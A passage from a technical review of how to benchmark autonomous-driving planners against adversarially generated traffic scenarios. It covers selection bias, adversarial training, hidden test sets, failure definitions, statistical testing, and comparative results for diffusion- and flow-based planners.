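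The two generators are not fully independent. Both made cut-ins and braking attacks from the same highway scenes, so a planner that learned to expect those two situations would improve on both tests. The first row of the table also looks worse than it should, because the researchers chose scenarios that either the published planner or the version without added scenarios had failed or nearly failed. They point out that this biases the test against the version without added scenarios. The bias doesn't affect comparisons between the versions trained on generated scenarios.

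Even so, training data can affect a ranking considerably. In these results, the same planner fails 37% or 22% of the first test, depending on what data its developers added. A tester who runs one planner with its published weights and another after adversarial training is partly comparing their training data.

### Training and testing in five kinds of traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the same idea to more generators. Its method, ADV-0, alternates between training a driving agent and training an adversary. The adversary proposes several paths, estimates how much reward the agent would earn against each, and learns to prefer those with the lower rewards. The version without this learning step still picks harmful paths but does not get better at proposing them.

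The researchers trained agents in five ways and tested each in five kinds of traffic. Replay is the recorded traffic without an attack. CAT and SAGE are earlier attack generators, and the rule-based attack follows hand-written instructions. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Trained with | Replay | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule-based attack |
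|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
| ADV-0 without learning | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Rule-based attack | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| Replay | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |

The agents trained with ADV-0 crash least in every kind of traffic, including the three attacks from other methods. This is better evidence of safer driving than a test against ADV-0 alone. The paper says that agents trained with the other methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones, but these averages hardly show that. The agents trained with CAT crash about as often against CAT as those trained with the rule-based attack, and they do better than those agents against the rule-based attack.

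Fine-tuning with ADV-0 also improved two learned planners, PlanTF and SMART. PlanTF's crash rate fell by 12.7 points against ADV-0 and by 10.2 to 11.2 points against the other three attacks, so most of the gain carried over to attacks the planner had not trained on. In replayed traffic, the crash rate fell by only 2.1 points.

Fine-tuning also changed which planner looked better:

| Planner | Replay | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Rule-based attack |
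|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, original | 22.0% | 42.0% | 38.5% | 40.7% | 35.2% |
| SMART, original | 25.5% | 46.0% | 43.3% | 44.8% | 38.4% |
| SMART, fine-tuned | 23.0% | 34.0% | 31.3% | 35.2% | 29.2% |

The original PlanTF crashes less than the original SMART everywhere, but more than the fine-tuned SMART under every attack. Using several attack generators would not reveal that the comparison with the fine-tuned SMART is uneven, because all four attacks give the same ranking. The tester has to find out what each planner was trained on, then either give all of them the same adversarial training or report the planners with and without it separately.

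### Choosing scenarios without the planners

The cleanest remedy is to write the scenario criteria before running any planner. For their main comparison of generators, Zeng and colleagues drew 100 cases per dataset and scenario type by a fixed rule, after they finished developing the method. Only 24 of the 400 cases overlapped with those used during development. They also cite earlier work on CommonRoad that makes a scene harder by moving the other traffic to reduce the space the ego vehicle can safely reach. This measure of difficulty depends on the road and the traffic, not on any planner's mistakes.

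Many scenarios will be too easy if they are chosen independently of the planners being compared. If good planners fail only 5% of them, a set of 100 produces about five failures per planner, which is too few to tell the planners apart. The tester then has to run many more scenarios or make the selection criteria stricter. Stricter criteria keep the scenarios independent as long as the tester bases them on something like the required braking and not on which planners crash.

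### Using several source planners

If the generator needs a source planner, the tester can use several and combine the results. The four AdvSim sets show how much the combining method matters. In the table, each set is assumed to have the same number of scenarios.

| Scenarios counted | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets | 24.4% | 26.3% | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| All except those made against the planner itself | 24.2% | 20.9% | 15.4% | 11.3% |

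NMP comes last on all four sets combined because the attack on it worked unusually well. Excluding the scenarios aimed at each planner from that planner's score moves NMP ahead of IL, which matches their order in the original scenes. A pooled set is especially unfair when someone adds a fifth planner, because a quarter of the scenarios target each of the first four and none target the fifth.

However, leaving out each planner's own scenarios means that every planner is tested on a different set. P3's results exclude the scenarios that were hardest for the other planners, while IL's exclude the easiest. It is fairer to compare two planners only on the scenarios made against neither of them. For P3 and PLT, these are the sets made against IL and NMP, on which P3 collides in 10.4% of scenarios and PLT in 12.0%, reducing P3's lead from 4.1 percentage points to 1.6.

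This leaves only half of the scenarios for comparing each pair when there are four source planners, and none when there are two. Each additional source planner also requires another full round of generating and checking scenarios.

### Stand-in planners

Another option is to generate the scenarios by attacking planners that are not in the comparison. The AdvSim results suggest choosing strong ones, because scenarios generated against a weak planner may not be difficult for other planners. Even then, the compared planner most similar to an attacked one may be at a disadvantage, for instance if both come from the same training code.

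Xu, Ding and colleagues, in *SafeBench* (2022), used four reinforcement learning agents to select scenarios. They built 3,140 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator with four generators, including AdvSim, ran the agents through all of them, and kept the 2,352 in which at least two agents crashed. These agents received only basic information, such as their speed and whether a vehicle was ahead. The researchers also evaluated agents that used camera or bird's-eye images. Those agents were not used to select the scenarios, but they had learned with the same four algorithms as the agents that were.

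But Xu and colleagues also ranked the basic four on the scenarios they had helped to select:

| Agent | Crashes on the selected scenarios | Overall score in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 60.3% | 0.819 |
| DDPG | 78.0% | 0.603 |
| TD3 | 78.3% | 0.830 |
| SAC | 82.9% | 0.833 |

These crash rates are high partly because of how the scenarios were selected. At least two of the four agents crash in every scenario, so the average crash rate across the four can't be lower than 50% if the runs repeat exactly.

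The rule can also change the ranking, because it removes every scenario in which only one agent crashed, which benefits an agent with an unusual weakness. Keeping every scenario in which at least one agent crashed would have preserved each agent's number of crashes, and therefore the order of the four agents. It would still favour an agent added later, because the discarded scenarios might include some in which only that agent would crash.

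At least one of the generators searched for attacks using a separate SAC agent, so SAC may have come last because some of the scenarios exploited its weaknesses. The published averages don't separate this effect from SAC simply being worse in dangerous situations.

Selection also changed what the test covered. It removed 87% of one generator's scenarios in which an obstacle appears during a turn, but none of its lane-change scenarios. A filter meant to make a test harder can therefore shift it towards a few types of situation. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance how many scenarios of each type to keep.

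### Why a public test loses value

A public fixed test works best when it is new. After that, developers can see which scenarios their planner fails, adjust the planner and run the test again. Even if nobody cheats, choosing the best-scoring of many versions is enough to inflate the score.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a planner on 100 scenarios, and every version would fail 20% of the time in the long run. By chance, their measured failure rates will typically vary by about 4 points. If the versions fail independently, the best of the 20 will usually score around 12% or 13%, and the team that publishes it will appear to have made a large improvement. With 2,000 scenarios, the best version would score about 18%. Versions of one planner tend to fail on the same scenarios, which makes the effect smaller. But developers can also improve their score on purpose by studying individual failures.

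Adversarial training adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues retrained P3 with AdvSim scenarios, and its collision rate under attack fell from 32.0% to 17.7%. In the original scenes it fell only from 8.5% to 7.3%. Training on difficult recorded scenes instead reduced the rate under attack to 21.1%, so much of the gain did not require training on scenarios from the generator used in the test. When a tester reuses stored attacks, a retrained planner can also improve merely because it differs from the planner the search targeted.

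### Hidden test sets

Organisers can keep the scenarios secret to prevent developers from tuning to the test. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes how the AlpaSim challenge does this for planners that drive from camera images. Teams submit their planner as a software package, and the organisers run it on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. Every team gets the same fixed number of official submissions. Teams can use smaller public sets for their own experiments.

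The limit on submissions matters even though outsiders can't see the scenes, because each score reveals something about them. In the example with 100 scenarios, a team that could submit only three of its 20 versions would expect a best score of about 17%, instead of the 12% or 13% it would expect from submitting all 20.

Organisers could run a fixed adversarial test in the same way, although KE:SAI does not describe the scenes as adversarial. They would have to pay for the computing, and the teams would have to share working copies of their planners. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the crashes were avoidable or whether the scenarios came from one of the competitors. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the selection rules, the results of the reference drivers and a sample of the scenarios, then releasing the whole set once a new one replaces it.

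Hidden tests also need replacing eventually. KE:SAI says organisers have to reconsider the task when progress levels off. On NAVSIM, its earlier benchmark, teams now commonly add a lot of complexity for small gains. Replacing an adversarial set is fairly quick when a generator can solve hundreds of scenes an hour, but the organisers then have to rerun the older planners, since scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

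### A new attack as a second check

Attacks searched for separately against each planner are a poor basis for a ranking, but they can reveal a planner that has become good at the fixed test without becoming much safer, because developers can't tune a planner to attacks that haven't been found yet.

The ADV-0 experiments show how much an attacker gains from information about its target. The researchers attacked IDM and a trained reinforcement learning agent with several versions of the same path generator:

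| How the adversary gets its path | IDM crashes | Learned agent crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Replays the recording | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Samples by likelihood in ordinary traffic | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Favours paths that should harm this agent | 40.1% | 36.3% |
| The same, after training the generator on attacks against learned agents | 45.8% | 40.7% |

Most of the increase came from choosing a path for the particular agent. The attacker does this by comparing each candidate with the agent's recent paths, which is much faster than simulating every candidate but doesn't always find the path that is worst for the agent. In a separate check with 32 candidates, the agent's average reward was 29.9 with this method, 27.6 when the researchers simulated all the candidates and picked the worst, and 43.2 when they picked at random.

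An attacker can also look for failures that a test built around collisions would miss. In the same check, an attacker that aimed only for collisions caused crashes in 57% of runs and other failures in 8%, while one that tried to reduce the agent's whole reward caused crashes in 51% and other failures in 21%. The other failures included stalling at an intersection and leaving the route.

For the second check, the tester should use the same generator and number of attempts against every planner, and leave out unavoidable crashes. The tester should report the results beside the fixed test's failure rates, not average the two together. If one planner has the lowest failure rate on the fixed test but fails far more easily than the others under a new attack, its developers may have tuned it to the test, or the stored attacks may have missed its weaknesses. The tester can find out which by examining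 the new crashes and making fresh scenarios of the same types without using any of the planners.

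## Running the planners and testing the difference

Before running any planner, the tester has to write down what counts as a failure. Suppose planners A and B each drive through the same 100 scenarios, and the tester counts their failures under four plausible definitions:

| Definition of failure | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 14 | 19 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 13 |
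| At-fault collision or leaving the road | 12 | 20 |
| nuPlan score of zero | 23 | 21 |

A has the most failures on the last count because in 11 more runs it stops and hardly moves again, which breaks nuPlan's minimum-progress rule. B does this in only one run, but it leaves the road more often. A tester who chooses the definition of failure after seeing these numbers can therefore choose which planner comes out ahead.

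Zeng and colleagues count at-fault collisions and leaving the road as failures. A planner that stops at the first sign of danger and never moves again would pass, so the tester should also report how far each planner got. Counting every score of zero as a failure catches such a planner but can also unfairly fail a careful one. nuPlan compares progress with that of the human driver in the original recording, who never met the adversary, so a planner that rightly waits behind a stopped adversary can fall below the 20% limit and score zero. *nuPlan-R* adds a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which every core metric (such as safety, comfort and efficiency) is above 0.5.

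Any definition based on a score also has the score's flaws. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) blocked a road with two parked cars in the CARLA simulator. One driving agent stopped and scored 39.1. Another hit the cars, pushed past them and scored 54.5. CARLA takes the share of the route completed and multiplies it by penalties, and the extra distance outweighed the penalty for the collision. Bulat and colleagues instead label each scenario in advance as passable or blocked. The correct result is a clean pass in a passable scenario and a stop in a blocked one.

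A planner's score also depends on how the protocol treats slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports two scores for the model Hydra-NeXt, 65.89 if driving too slowly lowers the score and 73.86 under a protocol that reports slowness separately and allows more time.

### nuPlan's rule for fault

nuPlan blames the planner for driving into another road user, but not for being hit from behind or while standing still. Side contact between two moving vehicles depends on the lane markings. In its documentation, nuPlan (2023) counts this contact as at-fault only if the ego vehicle is not fully inside one lane.

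In a cut-in, a small change in position can therefore change the verdict. The planner is at fault if the ego vehicle's front bumper hits the adversary, but not if the adversary merges into the ego vehicle's door while the ego vehicle keeps its lane. If the planner swerves to escape and puts a wheel over the lane marking, the same side contact becomes its fault, so the rule can penalise a planner for trying to avoid the crash. The tester can reduce this problem by publishing the not-at-fault collisions as well, and by checking disputed cases against a reference driver.

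nuPlan counts a contact that lasts several timesteps as one collision and then leaves that road user out of the later scoring. It also records how much speed the ego vehicle lost in an at-fault collision, which helps to separate scrapes from serious crashes. The ego vehicle has left the road if any corner of it is ever more than 0.3 m outside the drivable area. nuPlan allows the 0.3 m because the box it uses for the car is slightly too large.

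### Giving every planner the same conditions

In nuPlan's competition, each planner gets the route, the map and up to two seconds of history, and the simulator runs at 10 steps a second. All planners in the closed-loop tests use the same type of controller. But Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that users can choose other controllers, including one that follows every plan perfectly, so the same planner may drive differently in two people's nuPlan tests.

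Zeng and colleagues ran Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner with their published weights and had both replan every 0.1 seconds. A planner that replanned only every 0.5 seconds could have reacted to a cut-in up to 0.4 seconds later. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap would shrink by 2 m in those 0.4 seconds.

Moving a planner to another simulator makes it harder to keep the conditions equal. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona et al., 2025) tested eight planners in CARLA. Three had to detect other road users with cameras or lidar, while the other five got this information from the simulator. Diffusion Planner's trained network was left unchanged, and new code translated CARLA's maps and traffic into nuPlan's format. It scored 27.6 on whole routes, compared with 75.1 for PlanT 2.0, which also receives exact object positions. Part of that gap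 may come from the translation or the unfamiliar roads rather than the planning.

The test software can also affect the results. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes, and finds that its default controller can replace a model's own steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. That point can also be very different from the ones the model saw in training. The effects differed sharply between the two models tested, UniAD and VAD, so a controller setting could change a ranking. Before the test, it is worth checking that each planner reproduces its published score on a standard set.

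### Broken runs and control runs

Some runs end without a result because the planner's software crashes or takes too long. nuPlan's competition stops a run if the planner needs more than one second for a single step. Suppose a planner finishes 92 of 100 runs, fails in 10 of them and times out in the other 8. The planner's failure rate is 11% if the tester drops the time-outs and 18% if they count as failures. The second figure is better, because a car is in danger when its planner produces no plan. If the simulator caused the error, however, the tester should remove the scenario for every planner.

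When the cause of an error is unclear, the tester can calculate the failure rate twice, counting the run as a pass and then as a failure. Zeng and colleagues' reactive planner failed in 8 of 99 scenarios and raised an error in one more. Its failure rate over all 100 is therefore 8% or 9%, so the missing run makes little difference.

*MIRA-PRM* (2026) compares path planners for inspection robots and keeps all its failed runs. It also reports that the protocol called for five random seeds per planner, but the stored list contained only three. The planned measure, success on all five seeds, therefore couldn't be tested, and the paper reports success on three as a secondary result.

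Each planner should also drive the original scenes, without the attack. *CaRL* (2025) notes that most simulators, including nuPlan, have unavoidable simulation errors, and a planner can fail an ordinary scene through its own mistakes. Suppose A fails 1% of the original scenes and 12% of the adversarial scenarios, while B fails 11% and 20%. The attack adds 11 percentage points for A and 9 for B. B fails more often on both sets, but there is no sign that it handles the attack worse than A does.

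The control works best when everything except the attack stays the same. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each altered CARLA route with an ordinary one at the same location. Zeng and colleagues compared each scenario with its original scene, and none of the failures in the original scenes involved the vehicle that later became the adversary.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Diffusion and flow planners start each plan from random noise, so runs of the same scenario can end differently. If a planner crashes in half of all runs of a scenario, a single run gives a measured crash rate of either 0% or 100%. Four runs give a rate between those two values seven times out of eight.

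Rule-based planners may need only one run per scenario. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated a hard-braking scenario three times in CARLA. The rule-based driver's speed profile was identical each time, while that of a driver trained by reinforcement learning varied considerably. But the simulator can also add randomness. Bulat and colleagues found that CARLA runs differed even with a fixed traffic seed. A tester can check for this by running a few scenarios twice with identical settings.

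Four runs of one scenario are weaker evidence than one run of each of four scenarios. If the adversary leaves very little room, the planner will probably crash in all four, and the last three runs add almost nothing. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a failure rate, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

where *p* is the failure rate, *n* the number of scenarios and *m* the number of rollouts of each. The correlation *ρ* is 1 if all rollouts of a scenario end the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. With a failure rate of 12% and a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives:

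| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one run each | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 100 scenarios, four runs each | 400 | 2.9 points |
| 400 scenarios, one run each | 400 | 1.6 points |

A tester who treats the 400 runs of 100 scenarios as independent would report an error of 1.6 points when it is really 2.9.

Every stochastic planner should get the same number of rollouts per scenario, and the tester should average the results. Counting a scenario as failed if any rollout fails makes the result depend on the number of rollouts. A planner that crashes in 10% of rollouts has a 34% chance of crashing at least once in four.

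### An interval from whole scenarios

The bootstrap is a way of estimating uncertainty by drawing new samples from the results themselves. To compare two planners, the tester:

1. averages the rollouts of each planner within each scenario, so that one crash in four runs counts as 0.25
2. subtracts A's average from B's in each scenario
3. draws 100 scenarios at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and averages their differences
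4. repeats the draw 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages

If the range excludes zero, chance in the choice of scenarios is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Each time the tester draws a scenario, they include all its rollouts from both planners, because drawing rollouts individually would treat them as independent.

Scenarios can also be related to each other. For example, ten cut-ins made from one highway recording share a road and much of their traffic. Zeng and colleagues therefore draw scenarios in whole groups, with each group coming from the same scene, map or recording period. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether driving models follow spoken-style instructions, bases some of its intervals on 19 recordings, so its sample size in those tests is closer to 19 than to the number of scenes.

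*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) calculates intervals by scene and by whole driving log, and marks a change as unsupported if either interval includes zero. Calculating both is an easy way to check whether a result depends on a few recordings.

### Which scenarios each planner fails

Suppose again that A fails 12 of 100 scenarios and B fails 20, with one run each. Whether the difference could be chance depends on how many failures they share:

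| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Exact McNemar p | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 | 1.4 to 14.6 points |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.15 | −1.5 to 17.5 points |

McNemar's test ignores the scenarios in which both planners fail or both pass, because they don't help to separate the two. If the planners were equally good, each remaining scenario would be like a coin toss that decides which of them fails. In the top row there are 12 tosses, and 10 or more land on the same side about 4% of the time:

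$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 12 + 66}{2^{12}} = \frac{158}{4096} \approx 0.04$$

The numbers of ways A can be the planner that fails in zero, one or two of the 12 scenarios are 1, 12 and 66. The bottom row has 24 tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 16 happens about 15% of the time.

The failure rates are the same in both rows, so readers can't tell whether the difference is convincing if a paper reports only 12% and 20%. A list of results by scenario would let them judge. McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail for each scenario, so a tester who runs several rollouts of each scenario can use the bootstrap instead.

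Comparing more planners produces more differences by chance. Five planners make ten pairs, so the usual threshold of 0.05 is too loose. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If the smallest of ten p-values were 0.04, it would become 0.4. *When the Score Becomes the Target* applies this correction to each family of tests, including measurements left out of its final tables. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for multiple comparisons, so results near the threshold in their tables deserve more caution.

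A relative change can make a small difference in crash counts look large. In an open-loop test of the planner *MOVER* (2026), a change to the network lowered the collision rate from 0.19% to 0.12%, a relative drop of 38%. These rates represent 29 and 18 collisions in 5,119 observations, each checked three times. If a fair coin toss had assigned each of the 47 collisions to one of the two versions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. The collisions are also not fully independent, because some observations count more than once. *MOVER* reports the counts beside the rates and does not interpret the relative change.

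### How many scenarios are enough

Pal and colleagues report at-fault collisions in 23% and 26% of their 25 scenes for the two planners. With 25 scenes, each rate should be a multiple of 4%, and neither is. Eleven of the twelve percentages in that comparison match a whole number of scenes out of 23, so two scenes may have been excluded. If so, the planners differ by about one at-fault collision.

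A planner that passes all 100 scenarios could still fail about 3% of such scenarios in the long run. At that failure rate, it would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent scenarios, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

For two planners with true failure rates of 10% and 15%, the number of scenarios needed is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the difference, 0.05, and *D* is the share of scenarios that exactly one planner fails. The constants give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 significance level.

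| Both fail | Exactly one fails | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | About 280 |
| 5% | 15% | About 470 |
| 1.5% (failures unrelated) | 22% | About 690 |

A test with 100 scenarios would usually miss a gap of this size. Harder scenarios can help if they widen the gap, but not if they only make both planners fail more often.

### Variation between training runs

All these methods compare one trained copy of each planner. If a team trains the same network again with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, the new copy may drive differently. This variation matters if the claim is that one type of planner, such as flow matching, is better than another, but not if someone is just choosing between two published planners.

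For models trained by imitation, ordinary driving scores can vary little between training seeds. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) trained models with three seeds and scored them on NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates short plans in recorded scenes. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.16 to 0.23 points out of 100, which is still at least as large as the other sources of error on that benchmark. *SUV* (2026) evaluated one trained model on NAVSIM six times with a fixed seed and got the same score to two decimal places each time. Its scores varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 17.84, but over 12,146 scenes the standard error of the mean is only about 0.16 if the scenes are independent. An interval that covers only the choice of scenes could therefore leave out half or more of the variance. *GWMDriveVLA* warns that its own intervals exclude training variation.

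Reinforcement learning results can vary far more. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes two sets of training runs with the same configuration in the MetaDrive simulator. Their average rates of catastrophic outcomes differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points at each of three difficulty levels, and the rates for individual seeds ranged from 0% to 50%. The gap between planners A and B in the example is no larger than the gap between these two sets of runs of the same method.

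Diffusion planners also seem to vary between training runs. Pal and colleagues trained Diffusion Planner on 250,000, 650,000 and one million scenarios, and its score on one of their reactive nuPlan test sets went from 76.55 to 68.74 to 82.89. More data would not normally lower a planner's score by about 8 points, so part of the drop may be due to chance in training. They trained each version only once and leave tests with several seeds to future work.

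*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained three copies of each version of its agent, each with a different seed, and evaluated each copy nine times in CARLA. The 27 evaluations per version come from only three training runs, so the tester should average each copy's nine results before comparing copies.

With so few seeds, checking whether two planners' failure rates could overlap is more useful than a formal test. *CrashDojo* (2026) does this using the fact that no value in a set of three can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose one planner fails 15% of scenarios on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point over three seeds, and another fails 20%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The worst copy of the first planner then fails at most 16.2%, and the best copy of the second fails at least 18.3%, so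 every copy of the first beats every copy of the second. If the standard deviations were 2 and 3 points, the ranges could overlap. Readers can apply this check to any published table that gives a mean and a standard deviation.

The scenarios have to stay the same while the training seed changes. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising driving styles, initially used one seed both for training and for choosing the test drives. On its first seed, a model appeared to improve the results by 1.16 units. With the test drives fixed, the same model improved them by 0.07.

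### What to report

Another team can repeat the test if the report states:

- the scenarios, how the tester selected them, and which ones the tester excluded and why
- the definition of failure, the fault rule, and the date on which the tester settled them
- each planner's weights, training data and version, with or without refinement
- the inputs, history, replanning rate, controller and time limit, and the hardware
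- the simulator's version and settings, and the saved adversary motion or policy
- the number of rollouts and training runs, with all random seeds
- every planner's result in every scenario and its original scene, including crashed and timed-out runs
- the interval and test used, the groups of scenarios drawn together, and the number of comparisons made

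## Results for planners that are given object positions

When a planner receives exact object positions, a crash in an avoidable scenario comes from its prediction, its plan or the controller that carries out the plan. Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner both crash more often when another road user endangers them, and each does better than the other on some tests.

### Crashes in avoidable scenarios

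Zeng and colleagues ran both planners through 100 avoidable scenarios from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, and 100 from CommonRoad. Each planner also drove the same scenes without the attack. On CommonRoad, they also ran their simple reactive planner for reference.

| Dataset and planner | Fails in original scenes | Fails under attack | Increase in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
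| nuScenes, Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes, Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad, Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad, Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad, reactive planner | 1% | 8% | 7 (2 to 12) |

Two of the increases look a point off because of rounding. None of the intervals includes zero. Almost all the extra failures of the two learned planners were at-fault collisions with the adversary.

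Diffusion Planner failed less often than Flow Planner on both datasets. On nuScenes, the interval for its failure rate is 2% to 10%, compared with 11% to 24% for Flow Planner, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. On CommonRoad, the intervals are 8% to 20% and 8% to 28%, and the 5-point gap could easily be chance. The hand-weighted objective produced another 125 usable scenarios from nuScenes, where the gap was much wider, with Diffusion Planner failing in 11% and Flow Planner in 46%. Those attacks move the adversary further from its original path, by a median of 23.7 m instead of 9.4 m.

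Failure rates in the original CommonRoad scenes are low partly because the selection kept only scenes where Diffusion Planner's first plan was safe. Diffusion Planner still failed in 3% of them, presumably because it replans ten times a second and can drift away from that first plan.

The reactive planner had the lowest failure rate on CommonRoad, but this is weak evidence that a simple planner is safer. It ran in different simulation software, and its interval of 3% to 14% overlaps those of both learned planners.

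### The attacks that caused the failures

Two types of attack accounted for most of the increase in Diffusion Planner's failure rate on nuScenes. The rate rose by 50 points in the four scenarios where another car turned across the planner's path, and by 20 points in the 11 where a pedestrian or cyclist crossed. It rose by only 2 points in cut-ins. Those 15 scenarios contributed about four of the roughly five extra failures per 100 scenarios, but the intervals for the two types are wide, at 0 to 100 points for turning cars and −2 to 57 points for crossing pedestrians and cyclists.

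Flow Planner had more trouble with ordinary traffic. On nuScenes, its failure rate rose 11 points when the car ahead braked. Its average increase was 15 points, so at least one other type of attack must have raised the rate by more. On CommonRoad, braking by the car ahead added 12 points to Diffusion Planner's failure rate and 17 to Flow Planner's, while cut-ins added 4 and 9 points, respectively.

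The specifications for all these attacks require that the ego vehicle be able to escape without leaving its lane, so slowing down should normally have been enough. A planner that fails either brakes too late or too little, or does not predict that the other road user will cross its path.

### Two diffusion planners that only brake

Pal and colleagues compared Diffusion Planner with their own variant, SSDS-DP, under a harder attack, in which the adversary combines a cut-in with braking and keeps reacting to the ego vehicle. Diffusion Planner's network uses a description of the scene to generate the plan, but the plan does not change that description. In SSDS-DP, the plan and the scene description update each other in the early layers and are merged in the later ones.

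| 25 highway scenes | Diffusion Planner, no adversary | Diffusion Planner, attacked | SSDS-DP, no adversary | SSDS-DP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score | 80.49 | 67.29 | 84.65 | 53.96 |
| At-fault collisions | 4% | 23% | 4% | 26% |
| Time to collision within bounds | 91% | 87% | 96% | 70% |
| Comfortable driving | 70% | 61% | 83% | 78% |

The attack lowered SSDS-DP's score by 31 points and Diffusion Planner's by 13, although their collision rates under attack are only 3 percentage points apart. Most of the difference must therefore come from runs without an at-fault crash. If every such crash scored zero, the average score of the other runs rose from 84 without an adversary to 87 under attack for Diffusion Planner, but fell from 88 to 73 for SSDS-DP. Low times to collision can explain some of SSDS-DP's drop, because they take away 5 of a run's 16 weight points, but they would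 account for at most about 8 points of it.

The time-to-collision figures are also hard to interpret, because a planner can apparently do well on this measure and still hit the adversary. Diffusion Planner crashed in 23% of runs but went below the threshold in only 13%, so in at least 10% of runs it crashed without a recorded time below the threshold.

The safer conclusion from Pal and colleagues' results is that two planners with similar benchmark scores lost very different amounts under the same type of attack, at least in 25 hand-picked scenes and with one trained copy of each planner. They conclude that the stronger planner on the standard benchmark was the weaker one under attack, but their benchmark scores give only limited support for calling SSDS-DP stronger. In the six nuPlan tests of the versions they attacked, SSDS-DP won three by less than half a point each, and Diffusion Planner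 won the other three by about 3 points each. SSDS-DP did have a clear lead in the original versions of the 25 scenes.

A more consistent weakness in the individual runs is that both planners only brake and never swerve. Both did equally badly at intersections, where Pal and colleagues argue that braking alone cannot resolve the conflict. The paper gives no failure rates for these scenarios.

However, a lack of evasive steering can't explain all the failures at crossings. Diffusion Planner also did badly against turning cars in the scenarios of Zeng and colleagues, where slowing down was normally enough.

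### Three versions of InterPlan

InterPlan tests steering more directly, because many of its scenarios require the planner to pass an obstacle or change lanes. Nie and colleagues report scores on a full set, a smaller set called InterPlan10, and their own InterPlan-LongTail. AWM-Planner is their retrained version of Plan-R1. PlanTF is an earlier planner trained by imitation, and MOBIL is a lane-change rule that can be added to IDM.

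| Planner | Full set | InterPlan10 | InterPlan-LongTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 69.64 | 41.81 | 45.93 |
| Flow Planner | 61.82 | 35.42 | 31.06 |
| AWM-Planner | 58.74 | 45.92 | 40.70 |
| PLUTO | 57.74 | 42.87 | 38.46 |
| Plan-R1 | 56.64 | 40.95 | 34.89 |
| Diffusion Planner | 50.07 | 24.75 | 29.96 |
| PlanTF | 47.72 | 33.00 | 32.38 |
| IDM / IDM with MOBIL | 47.07 | 31.28 | 38.49 |

The ranking depends on which version of the benchmark is used. PDM-Closed is first on the full set and on LongTail but third on InterPlan10. Flow Planner is second on the full set, fifth on LongTail and seventh on InterPlan10. Diffusion Planner ranks above PlanTF on the full set but below it on LongTail and InterPlan10.

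The InterPlan10 scores agree closely with those in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, which gives PDM-Closed 42 and IDM with MOBIL 31. InterPlan10 therefore appears to be the published benchmark of 80 scenarios, with ten of each type, and the full set a different and easier mixture. Readers comparing scores across papers need to check which version each paper used. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) report 72 for a new rule-based planner called RAD, 30 points above the 42 they report for PDM-Closed. Comparing RAD's score with PDM-Closed's 69.64 would make the improvement look much smaller.

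PDM-Hybrid's score of 41.61 on the full InterPlan set looks strange because it is 28 points below PDM-Closed's. PDM-Hybrid is a version of PDM-Closed with a learned component, and the two score within 0.1 points of each other on Val14 in both traffic modes. Either the edited scenes expose a fault in the learned component or the two runs used different settings.

A planner can also get a high InterPlan score without doing what the scenario requires. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so it never reached the goal lane in the original benchmark's 30 lane-change scenarios. It still averaged 62 on each of the three types of lane-change scenario by driving safely and smoothly in the wrong lane. It scored 74 at edging around a parked vehicle, 18 at construction zones, 9 at overtaking and 0 at accident sites.

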